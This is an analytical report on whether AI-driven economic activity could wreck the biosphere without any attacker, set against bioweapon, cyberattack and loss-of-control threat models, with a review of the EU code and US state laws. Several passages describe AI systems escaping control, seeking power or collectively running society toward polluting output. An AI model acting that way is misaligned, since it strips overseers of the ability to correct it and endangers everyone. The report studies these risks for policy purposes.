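# AI risks to the biosphere, and whether threat models built on bioweapons and cyberattacks miss them

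## Background: the usual AI catastrophe scenarios and what the biosphere does for people

In most accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, someone uses an AI system to make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid, or the system escapes human control and does the harm itself. Some researchers think these accounts leave out damage to the biosphere, which is all living things on Earth together with the air, water and soil processes they depend on and help maintain. Economic activity driven by AI could wear down the biosphere until it no longer kept people alive, even if nobody wanted this outcome and every machine involved worked exactly as its owner intended.

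*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes short fictional stories of both kinds. In one, a robotics company in armed conflict with governments secretly has its machines set up a weapons laboratory to make lethal pathogens and a vaccine for its own staff. The company spreads the pathogens by drone, and most people die within months. In another, robots take over nearly all paid work, and in region after region land comes to earn more under solar panels and machine infrastructure than under crops. Food runs short, pollution rises to levels that poison people but don't affect machines, and most of the remaining humans die within a few years of the world giving up farming. The farmland story is only fiction, and a great deal would have to go wrong in politics and economics before it could happen. But unlike in the pathogen story,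 police would have nobody obvious to arrest.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies who or what could cause a harm, by what means, to what target, through what steps and with what result. Each part is easy to identify in the pathogen story. The company is the actor, the pathogens and drones are its means, the human population is the target, the steps run from laboratory to release to infection, and the result is mass death.

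"Threat modeling" has a narrower sense in computer security. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the term implies a threat actor, and prefers "risk modelling" because some AI risks have no clear actor.

The choice of word matters because the actor often enters the arithmetic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each scenario from an actor, a target and a "vector", which is the type of attack. For misuse they then estimate four quantities, and in simplified form the calculation is:

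expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

In an invented example, fifty criminal groups make four attempts a year each, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and a success costs the victim $10 million. That makes ten successes and $100 million of damage a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success, expected damage rises to $200 million, and the extra $100 million is the model's contribution, or "uplift". Murray and colleagues use the same logic, but they ask experts for ranges and run simulations over them.

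That formula requires a count of attackers, which does not apply when a farming region turns into an industrial park. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method suits diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time, such as labour market disruption. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses a less restrictive template, a 1981 definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Both of Critch and Tsimerman's stories fit that definition, so risk analysis can handle a slow harm that nobody intends, even if the most developed AI risk models start from an attacker.

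### The usual scenarios

*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (ABC News, 2026), by two Associated Press reporters, covers the catastrophes that researchers discuss most widely, including engineered disease, nuclear war and AI systems that act without human authorisation. Companies and governments give most of their attention to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

In the biological case, a person or group uses AI to help design, produce and release a pathogen. The worry is that AI could supply some of the expertise that such an attack has required. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, progressively more harmful. The same research could have served vaccine development, which is partly why such requests are hard to judge. According to Inside Privacy's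 *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international expert panel behind that report considers it still uncertain how much AI adds to the real-world danger, because producing a weapon involves practical obstacles that advice does not remove.

A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so AI could in principle carry out all of it. The damage depends on the target, and common examples are the power supply and the banking system. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably without modern AI. The AI systems of late 2026 can write and run code for hours with little supervision, which is as useful to an intruder as to a programmer. Anthropic reported blocking attempts at cyberattacks too.

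Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Chin separates a sudden form from a gradual one. The argument for the sudden form is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system would tend to seek them. Chin notes that people who make this argument seldom spell out the physical steps by which everyone then dies. In the gradual form, AI displaces human labour across the economy, and people lose their influence along with their jobs. The spread of AI agents makes both forms a current concern. Agents carry out long tasks without a person approving each step, which leaves less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm.

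Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an advisory council to OpenAI, told the Associated Press that the arguments for these scenarios were "sci-fi" and helped AI companies recruit.

The familiar scenarios do include some environmental destruction. In one old thought experiment, an AI system turns all of Earth into paper clip factories, which would destroy the biosphere. The farmland scenario differs because the damage comes through a land market rather than from a single runaway machine.

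### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. An accident is unintended harm from a particular system that either failed at its task or succeeded at something its makers did not want. Structural risk comes from the way many AI systems, firms and institutions interact, with no single attacker or faulty system to blame.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 illustrates the structural kind of risk. One large sell order set off a wave of selling by high-speed trading programs, and in less than half an hour American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded. Each program was following its own trading rules, and the crash came from the way they reacted to one another.

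These categories overlap. If competition pushes a firm to release a system too early and an accident follows, the causes include both a faulty product and structural pressure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend), harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as interacting pathways, and hold that none of this requires an AI to be hostile. The farmland story is mainly structural. Chin also includes environmental harm among six catastrophic AI risks and classes it as unintentional harm that falls on outsiders. However, Chin traces that harm through data centres' electricity use and the resulting carbon emissions, and does not cover what an AI-run economy might do to land or water.

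Severity is separate from cause. A catastrophic harm kills very many people or does comparable damage; Chin gives several million deaths as an example. An existential harm ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. A famine that killed 100 million people would be catastrophic, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. Damage to the biosphere would affect their chances of recovery, because they would need soil, water and a climate in which crops grow.

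### Life-support functions

The biosphere's life-support functions provide things people cannot live without, such as breathable air, fresh water, fertile soil, pollination and a tolerable climate. Some of these functions are easy to overlook because they work by absorbing damage. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), land and oceans have taken up more than half of the greenhouse gases that people emitted over the past 150 years, and the planet would already be considerably hotter without that uptake. Forests moderate the local climate, and wetlands store carbon that would otherwise be in the air.

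People have destroyed such functions regionally many times, usually in pursuit of something useful. Global Challenges Foundation's *Ecological Collapse* (2026) cites the Aral Sea in Central Asia, once the fourth-largest lake in the world. Large irrigation projects shrank it by 90 per cent and ruined livelihoods and public health around it. In this report, biosphere disruption means such damage on a continental or planetary scale, whatever the cause.

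### Planetary boundaries

The planetary boundaries framework, which scientists proposed in 2009, is the best-known attempt to measure how close the world is to that kind of damage. It sets limits on human pressure on nine processes that keep the Earth system stable. For each process, the researchers choose one or two measurable indicators, called control variables, and set a level beyond which the risk of large and lasting change rises. A second, higher level marks the start of the high-risk zone. The reference point is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady climate in which people developed farming and cities.

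The table shows one indicator for each process, with limits and readings from the 2025 assessment. The last column gives the zone in the 2026 assessment, as reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

| Process | Indicator | Limit | 2025 reading | Zone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 parts per million | 423 | High risk |
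| Biosphere integrity | Share of pre-industrial plant growth that people appropriate | 10% | 30% | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen fixed for farming, per year | 62 million tonnes | 165 million tonnes | High risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | Over the limit; no figure | High risk |
| Land use | Forest left, as share of original cover | At least 75% | 59% | Increasing risk |
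| Fresh water | Land with human-disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation (a mineral that shells need) | At least 2.86 | 2.84 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols (airborne particles) | Difference in haze between hemispheres | 0.10 | 0.063 | Safe |
| Ozone layer | Average ozone, in Dobson units | At least 277 | 285.7 | Safe |

Climate change counts as high-risk because one of its two indicators, the extra heat that human activity traps, is at about twice its high-risk level. The other indicator, carbon dioxide, is still below its high-risk level of 450 parts per million.

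Seven of the nine limits have now been crossed, up from four in 2015, and pressure on all seven is at a record high, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), to which more than 60 scientists contributed. One reason for caution is that the assessment comes from a laboratory at one institute, whose director, Johan Rockström, was first author of the 2009 paper in *Nature* that introduced the framework to a wide audience. Another is that some limits were crossed only narrowly. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025, when the team had just raised the minimum after a better estimate of pre-industrial conditions, and the reading was only 0.02 below the new minimum. The nitrogen and forest figures are much less open to dispute.

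Crossing a limit does not mean that collapse has begun. Researchers set some limits, including the one for climate, with known thresholds in mind, but for land and fresh water the risk rises gradually and they have to decide how much is too much. The framework also includes a reassuring case, the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

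### Tipping points

A tipping point is a level of pressure past which a system changes state largely on its own and may not change back when the pressure is removed. Melting ice is the standard example. Ice reflects sunlight, while open water is dark and absorbs it, so melting causes more warming and more melting.

Suppose the ice on a bay lasts as long as the air averages below −2 °C (the temperatures here are invented). Open water is darker than ice and absorbs much more heat, so once the ice melts, the bay freezes again only when the air averages below −6 °C. If the bay is frozen at −4 °C and the air warms to −1 °C, the ice melts. If the air then cools back to −4 °C, the bay stays open, and getting the ice back takes another two degrees of cooling. At −4 °C, the bay can therefore be frozen or open, depending on its history.

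This is why removing the cause may not undo the damage. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) treats coral reefs as already past their tipping point and at risk of no longer functioning within a decade. Preventing that would require bringing global warming back below 1.0 °C in the long run; the average for 2024 was 1.55 °C. Crossing one tipping point can also help trigger another. It is much less certain how many people a wider ecological collapse would kill.

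### What kinds of evidence bear on the claim

The claim that AI could wreck the biosphere with no attacker involved depends on a series of smaller claims, and no single kind of evidence can support them all. Policy documents can show whether laws and company tests overlook the danger, but not how large the danger is. A written scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but not how probable it is. Physical calculations can put an upper limit on how much heat or land use the Earth could take, but they can't show whether anyone would build an economy large enough to reach it.

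Experiments with AI agents measure behaviour directly, but in simulated worlds far simpler than a fishery or a forest. Laboratory work can show that a dangerous organism or chemical is possible to make, but that doesn't mean it would spread across a continent.

Studies of AI already in use describe real effects, but these effects are early and hard to separate from economic changes that would have happened anyway. Much of the work is also exploratory. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) combines a literature review with six interviews, two for each of three case studies, and presents the interviews as illustrations rather than as empirical evidence.

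Earth-system research has by far the most data behind it, and it measures human pressure as a whole. The Potsdam institute's 2025 assessment lists causes such as burning fuel, clearing forest, spreading fertiliser and making synthetic chemicals. AI is not on the list, so anyone using these findings in an argument about AI has to show separately that AI will increase those activities. Expert surveys can cover the whole chain from AI to ecological collapse, but the experts have no past case of an AI-driven collapse to check their judgement against.

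## The argument that damage to the biosphere is a different kind of risk

The argument comes in pieces from several papers. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Most accounts of AI catastrophe, and the safeguards that follow from them, look for a person who means harm or an AI system that does something its makers did not want.
2. AI can add to the pressure on the biosphere with neither of these present, simply by making ordinary economic activity cheaper, faster or larger.
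3. That pressure adds up across many users and firms, can pass thresholds that are hard to reverse, and may go unnoticed until late.
4. Safeguards that examine one model, one user or one request at a time cannot stop harm of this form.
5. People depend on the biosphere's life-support functions, so enough of this damage would be catastrophic.

Conclusion: there is a route to catastrophe that the usual threat models miss, and it needs threat models and safeguards of its own.

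Whether AI's risk to the biosphere differs in kind from misuse depends on how the harm comes about and what safeguards can catch. How much pressure AI adds and how bad an ecological collapse would be are separate questions of measurement.

Academic overviews support the first premise fairly well. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has five headings for gradual catastrophes: epistemic erosion (people losing their grip on what is true), power concentration, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement. None is ecological. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) is half about the environment, yet its entry on existential risk covers only loss of control, bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear war. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) sorted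 167 papers on the harms of large general-purpose AI models, all from 2023 or earlier. Nineteen papers dealt with environmental harm to ecosystems or the planet. Only one paper considered the biosphere under extreme or catastrophic risk.

### Who argues for it

Schön and colleagues offer the fullest definition of AI's systemic environmental risks. They define them as large-scale harms to climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other Earth-system processes that cut across economic sectors. These harms come less from the electricity and water that AI uses than from its effects once it is built into farming, transport, energy and other sectors. They spread through indirect channels and feedback loops, and they are hard to attribute, unevenly distributed and possibly irreversible. This is a working definition in a young field, and one weakness is that it makes "hard to attribute" part of the term's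 meaning, so it cannot serve as evidence that AI's environmental harms are in fact hard to attribute.

Their framework has three levels: structural conditions (concentrated power, weak governance, market pressure and opaque technology) at the bottom, mechanisms that amplify harm in the middle, and observable impacts at the top. For example, competition pushes a delivery firm to buy route-planning software, which cuts fuel and time per delivery. Customers then order more often, and total mileage and emissions rise. The structural conditions also reinforce one another. Powerful firms lobby against regulation, weak regulation lets them pass environmental costs on to others, competition rewards secrecy about those costs, and secrecy keeps customers dependent on the firms. The framework gives an auditor a list of places to look, but not an estimate of how often the structural conditions lead to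 observable impacts.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, distinguishes these risks most directly from those studied in AI safety research, which "targets a different class of risks". Safety researchers mainly ask whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended and stays controllable. Pérez-Ortiz considers this work essential but also asks how a well-behaved system affects the world once millions of people use it. For example, drones that reduce pesticide use score well when measured by chemicals per field. But small farmers mostly can't get them, so the drones help large single-crop farms expand, and these farms rely heavily on pesticides. Pérez-Ortiz also cites studies of driverless cars. Automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average, but easier travel could increase the distance households drive by 2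 to 47 per cent. Counting manufacture and extra travel, a driverless electric car may emit about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas over its life than one with a driver.

Pérez-Ortiz uses cases like these to support a claim that others can try to falsify. The claim is that in "wicked" problems, where people disagree about the goal and every intervention changes the system, AI systems that pursue efficiency or narrow objectives without regard to feedbacks and long-term effects are "more likely to exacerbate systemic instability than to mitigate it". Pérez-Ortiz deserves credit for offering a falsifiable claim, but the proposed test doesn't fit it well. The test would compare conventional systems with ones that follow Pérez-Ortiz's design principles, and count against the claim if the new designs did no better. This tests the proposed remedy rather than the claim about conventional AI. The new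 designs could fail even if conventional AI were as harmful as Pérez-Ortiz fears, or they could outperform conventional AI that was already mildly helpful.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues supply the word "biospheric", which they use for damage to ecosystems and to the planet as a whole, including the resulting harm to people. Mining the metals for computer chips, for instance, can spoil land, break up a local community and injure the miners. The researchers regard most talk of catastrophic AI risk as speculation that distracts from present harms. Their review supports the complaint that AI governance neglects the environment, but gives no evidence that the neglected harm could be catastrophic.

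In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developed in an economy whose goal is endless growth will serve that goal, so even an obedient system would reproduce the economy's faults. If AI brought explosive growth, they expect the increase in activity to outweigh any gain in efficiency. Such growth is far from certain, however, and the forecasts they collect range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to growth without precedent. They also write from within post-growth economics, a school that already wanted rich countries to stop pursuing growth, and readers who reject that view will find the argument much less persuasive.

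### Testing the differences from misuse

An invented case makes the proposed differences easier to test. A thousand farms pump water from one aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water underground. Each farm takes 95,000 cubic metres a year, or 95 million in total, and rain puts back 100 million. Then every farm adopts an AI irrigation planner that cuts the water needed per hectare by 10 per cent. Crops become cheaper to grow, so each farm plants 25 per cent more land, and its yearly use becomes:

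95,000 × 0.90 × 1.25 = 106,875 cubic metres

Together the farms now take almost 107 million cubic metres, about 7 million more than the rain replaces. If the pumps can reach 70 million cubic metres of stored water, the wells run dry in about ten years. This is a rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain makes an activity cheaper and so increases its total amount, and here the increase more than cancels the saving.

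Nobody in this example wants to empty the aquifer, so the harm requires no intent. That separates it from misuse but not from every other AI risk, since Chin also rates gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict as unintentional. The distinction is also less clear once people know what is happening. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists, counts a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, farmers who have seen water levels fall and keep pumping cause the harm intentionally, even if they regret it.

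The target is also different, since bioweapons attack people and cyberattacks hit computers, while environmental damage can hit an aquifer. People still suffer in the end, which is why Domínguez Hernández and colleagues treat biospheric, social and individual harms as intertwined. The main difference is that the harm reaches people through a shared resource. Most victims of a released pathogen would have had nothing to do with the attacker or the AI model, so it is hard to accept Chin's further contrast, that environmental harm falls on outsiders while the harm from a biological attack stays mostly among those involved.

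Accumulation is a better candidate. In the usual calculation for misuse, each successful attack adds its own damage. The aquifer's fate depends on a total:

total pressure = number of users × activity per user × resource use per unit of activity

The stored water lasts as long as total use stays below what rain replaces. Once the total exceeds that level, even a farm using no more than before helps drain it. Chin notes that such environmental harm has no single triggering event and does not depend on an AI model's capabilities. The second point matters for safety testing because testers look for dangerous abilities, and an AI irrigation planner can help drain the water without having any. However, the harm from some misuse also accumulates, as a steady supply of disinformation can wear down trust in elections even though one piece does little.

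Thresholds and irreversibility do not distinguish damage to the biosphere from an epidemic as well as the argument requires. An epidemic also has a threshold, because it grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Much ecological damage, on the other hand, is gradual. Chin rates environmental risk as "linear", while Schön and colleagues include nonlinear effects in their definition. They are describing different things, since Chin considers only emissions from data centres. Some ecological damage does differ from an epidemic in how long it lasts, because epidemics end but extinct species do not come back.

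The claim about late detection is partly right. According to Pérez-Ortiz, only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life, sustainability or ecosystems, so people who follow them may not be looking for this kind of damage. But scientists constantly monitor forests, rivers and the atmosphere and publish the results, whereas someone building a pathogen would hide it. In the invented case, ordinary well measurements would show the water level falling within a few years. It would take longer to find the planner's part in the decline, because every farm's own records show a saving per hectare.

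Schön and colleagues call this the "attribution problem". Researchers may be able to estimate the combined impact of many AI systems, yet find it very hard to assign shares to one model, company or application, which gives companies plausible deniability. In the example, removing any one farm would barely change the overuse, and some farms might have expanded even without the planner. This does distinguish the risk from a typical attack, although an attacker can also be hard to identify and other structural risks have the same feature. In Slattery and colleagues' database, about a fifth of the risks they coded had an unclear cause or came from people and AI interacting.

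Finally, training a model to refuse requests is less effective against damage to the biosphere. An AI company can train its model to refuse to help with a pathogen, but a request to plan irrigation for forty hectares gives the model no reason to refuse. Rogers (2026), in *Constraining the Technosphere*, makes a similar point about training, arguing that nobody who rates a single answer can judge what millions of similar answers would do to the planet. Yet Rogers also proposes strict refusal rules for ecological harm. Software would translate a model's answers into formal statements and check them against ecological limits, though Rogers concedes that the translation step still needs testing. Such rules might catch one large project, such as a plan to drain a protected wetland. To catch the combined effect of a thousand farms drawing on the same aquifer, they would need figures for the whole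 aquifer, and a water authority with those figures could cap the pumping directly.

### Catastrophe without one decisive event

Two philosophers have described AI catastrophes that build up in roughly this way. Neither is mainly concerned with ecology, so their work is a useful check on whether the pattern makes sense in general.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. In the decisive version, an abrupt event, typically the act of a superintelligent system, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the accumulative version, many less severe disruptions caused by AI slowly wear down society's resilience until a shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The shock need not be large or related to AI. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor. Environmental stability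 appears only as part of the last of six groups of social risk. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so the hypothesis gives no way to tell how close a society is to collapse.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a similar idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to deserve study, and assumes a fairly familiar world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI has an insatiable goal.

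The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can shield themselves from the damage and lose the incentive to fix it, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

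Bales acknowledges that the list of harms leaves out AI's effects on the climate. They would be easy to add, since failed harvests would use up emergency capacity, and a public that couldn't agree on the facts would struggle to agree on water limits. These models make it reasonable to look for ways that AI could slowly lead to catastrophe through ecological damage, but they contain no evidence that this has begun.

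### Cause and target are separate questions

Much of the confusion about whether biosphere damage is "different" comes from lists that mix causes with effects. Slattery and colleagues tried to avoid this by classifying risks twice, once by how they arise and once by what they harm. But their classification by harm lists "malicious actors & misuse", which is a cause, alongside "socioeconomic & environmental harm". A reader of that list would think a risk had to be one or the other.

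The table crosses the two questions, using cases that mostly come from Chin. None of them needed modern AI.

| Target | Deliberate | Accidental | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | | |
| Computer systems | Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | | Stock market flash crash, 2010 |
| Life-support functions | Poachers hacking wildlife-tracking data | Shrinking of the Aral Sea | Damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants |

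People can deliberately harm every type of target, including the biosphere. The anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others, and Domínguez Hernández and colleagues mention that poachers can hack the data that conservationists collect on protected animals. Poaching is far too small to count as biosphere disruption, but deliberately spreading a crop disease across a continent would count.

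The bottom row has an entry for every cause. Refrigerators and air conditioners worked as intended, but the chemicals inside them thinned the ozone layer. The products were already in common use when scientists first proposed in 1974 that this could happen. The Aral Sea is harder to place. It goes under "accidental" because one identifiable programme caused the damage, but the planners diverted the water on purpose and only the damage was a side effect. The empty boxes would be easy to fill. Bales's example of an accident is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, and mass unemployment from automation would be a structural harm to people.

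A threat model has to specify both the cause of a harm, such as misuse, and its target, such as the biosphere, because neither can be inferred from the other.

### Objections

One objection is that existing threat models for loss of control already cover damage to the biosphere. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) takes this view from an environmental perspective. It calls superintelligence "an environmental risk" because the arguments that such a system could kill everyone also imply that it could destroy the whole biosphere.

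The aquifer case is a fair reply. Every farmer can switch the planner off, but they leave it on because their neighbours would keep pumping and one farm's restraint would save almost no water. No AI system has escaped anyone's control here, and people drained the Aral Sea without AI. Pérez-Ortiz argues more generally that well-aligned systems can still make existing crises worse.

The reply gets weaker as the damage gets larger. For ecological decline to threaten most of humanity, people would have to keep failing to stop it, perhaps for decades, while harvests failed. Governments did act on the ozone layer, but next time they might no longer be able to. Bales describes "systemic control loss", in which competition pushes companies and states to hand more and more decisions to AI, until AI systems collectively run most of society. Those systems might then maximise something easy to measure,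 such as economic output, even if that meant heavily polluting industry. This would be a loss of control in the broad sense, even if no single system disobeyed. Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story also depends on people having lost most of their economic power. The objection therefore fails for regional damage but has a lot of force for the worst outcomes.

A second objection is that all this is ordinary environmental harm, with AI as one more cause alongside tractors and electric pumps. Schön and colleagues give four reasons to think AI is special: it is useful in almost every sector, it spreads faster than regulators can respond, its workings are hard to inspect, and many applications rely on the same few models. The first reason also applies to electricity, and the last is the most distinctive. If a thousand farmers take bad planting advice from one model, they all make the same mistake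 in the same season, whereas farmers using their own judgement would make different mistakes. Schön and colleagues don't measure the size of this effect.

Even if AI does speed up the damage, many of the remedies are ordinary environmental ones. A cap on pumping protects the aquifer whether the extra demand comes from AI or from a rise in the price of cotton. The objection is mostly right about what the harm is and how to limit it. A threat model specific to AI would still help predict which pressures will grow, and how quickly, before caps are in place.

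The third objection, that some misuse also targets ecosystems, is correct, and the table has a cell for such cases. Biosphere risk therefore cannot be defined as risk without an attacker.

Damage to the biosphere still differs from misuse in two ways. The harm can come entirely from permitted uses that each look harmless, so checking users and requests won't catch it. Responsibility is also spread so widely that regulators may find no single model or company to hold to account. Both differences arise because the cause is structural, and mass unemployment from automation would share them. Damage to the biosphere has higher stakes, though, because a displaced worker may find another job or live on public support, but nobody can replace a continent's soil or rainfall.

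## What laws, company frameworks and official reports cover

The argument's starting premise is that existing safeguards target people who mean harm and AI systems that misbehave. Anyone can check this against the main rules, which are the European Union's code for the most advanced AI models, three American state laws and the AI companies' frontier safety frameworks. Each framework sets out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Two official reports from an international expert panel have also influenced which risks governments worry about.

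Documents fall into three groups by how they cover environmental damage. "Named with a required test" means that the document lists it as a risk and requires companies to assess their models for it. "Mentioned" means that the document lists it as a risk, but a company can end up not assessing its models for it. "Absent" means that the document does not list it as a risk. A passage on data centres' emissions is enough for "mentioned", although those emissions are a small part of what AI might do to the biosphere. Listing a bioweapon that also kills livestock does not count as covering environmental damage.

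By this standard, none of the documents names environmental damage with a required test. The European code comes closest.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means that the most advanced models' capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the European market. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show companies how to comply (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The code's wording has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*,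 2025).

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out two ways of identifying risks, and signatories have to use both. One is a fixed list of four risks in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. For each of the four, a company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.

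The other way requires the company to list further risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples in Appendix 1.1. These include "the environment, non-human welfare", along with privacy, public mental health, economic security and several more. The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic. Those go through the same procedure as the fixed four, and the rest need no test. A signatory must therefore consider the environment, but it would probably meet its commitment even if it did so only briefly and dismissed the risk for a plausible reason.

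To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread that impact at scale. If an AI irrigation planner led a thousand farms to drain their aquifer, the risk would not count as systemic, because an older and cheaper model could plan irrigation just as well. If the farms were in Central Asia, the impact on the EU market might also be too small.

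Samwald and colleagues also list six features that support calling a risk systemic but are not required, and the aquifer case has about half of them. The risk grows with the number of users, can set off other harms, and is hard to reverse. But it does not depend on advanced capabilities or develop quickly, and a few actors could not cause it.

The most extreme ecological scenarios fit the definition better than the everyday ones. A robot-run economy like the one in Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story would require capabilities well beyond today's, so the risk is specific to the most advanced models. A company could hardly dismiss it as ordinary environmental harm, but could still dismiss it as too speculative. However, under the code, signatories are to apply the precautionary principle where scientific data are lacking and to take account of how fast people are adopting AI.

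The EU's AI Office, which supervises these companies, could make environmental risks harder to dismiss without rewriting the rules. Signatories have to take account of relevant information from the office when they compile their list of risks, so they would have to consider any assessment of ecological risk that it published. However, in a statement at the head of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting urged the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They also recommended regular updates, for example every two years, and a fifth specified risk could naturally be added in one of these.

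While the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was being drafted, ALLAI (2024), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, recommended adding seven systemic risks, the third of which was "Environmental impact". The drafters did not put it among the specified risks. The third draft had a second list headed "Other types of risks for potential consideration". Civil society groups, concerned mainly about fundamental rights, objected to this list in a joint letter on the website of the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025). The final wording is firmer, since signatories "will draw upon" the examples, but the code still has two lists.

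The practical effect of the examples depends on what companies write. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework to show what compliance with the code could look like. It includes "non-human welfare" in a single sentence listing examples of risks that the company reviews. A real company could copy that sentence and do little else. Outsiders might never find out, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only as far as safety requires.

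The code is stricter about harm that has already happened. Under Measure 9.3, a company must report serious harm to the environment to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, compared with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This works for a chemical spill at a plant that an AI agent was running, but it works badly for the aquifer, because the harm doesn't happen on any one day and the model's part in it is hard to establish. The duty also begins only after the damage, so it cannot replace a test before release.

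Under another chapter of the code, companies record how much energy their models use. These records cover AI's direct footprint, but not what farms, mines or logistics firms do with AI.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws. Only California's SB 53 is in force. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027.

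All three require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term decides what the companies have to look for. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the California law, contains the definition that the other two follow. A harm has to pass three tests:

1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property.
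2. It arises from "a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.

Environmental damage can fairly easily meet the first test. If the dry aquifer cost each of the thousand farms $1.5 million in lost land value, the total would be $1.5 billion. The case fails the second test because the loss comes from years of pumping by a thousand separate owners. It also fails the third, because planning irrigation for a farmer who asked for it is neither a crime nor an escape. Removing the words "single incident" or adding pollution to the list of causes would not be enough on its own, so a state that wanted to cover cumulative harm would have to change both tests.

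Some sudden environmental disasters also fall outside the definition. Suppose an AI agent runs a waste business with nobody checking its work, and it saves money by dumping solvent into a reservoir, injuring 200 people. This is a single incident with enough victims to qualify, but illegal dumping isn't among the listed crimes. The case would count only if a prosecutor could call it assault, or if the agent had escaped its user's control.

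Deliberate attacks on the biosphere fit the definition better. If a model gave expert help in making a biological weapon and someone used the weapon to destroy $2 billion of wheat, the case would pass all three tests. The definition therefore covers AI harms to life-support functions that involve an attacker or an escaped system, but not structural harms.

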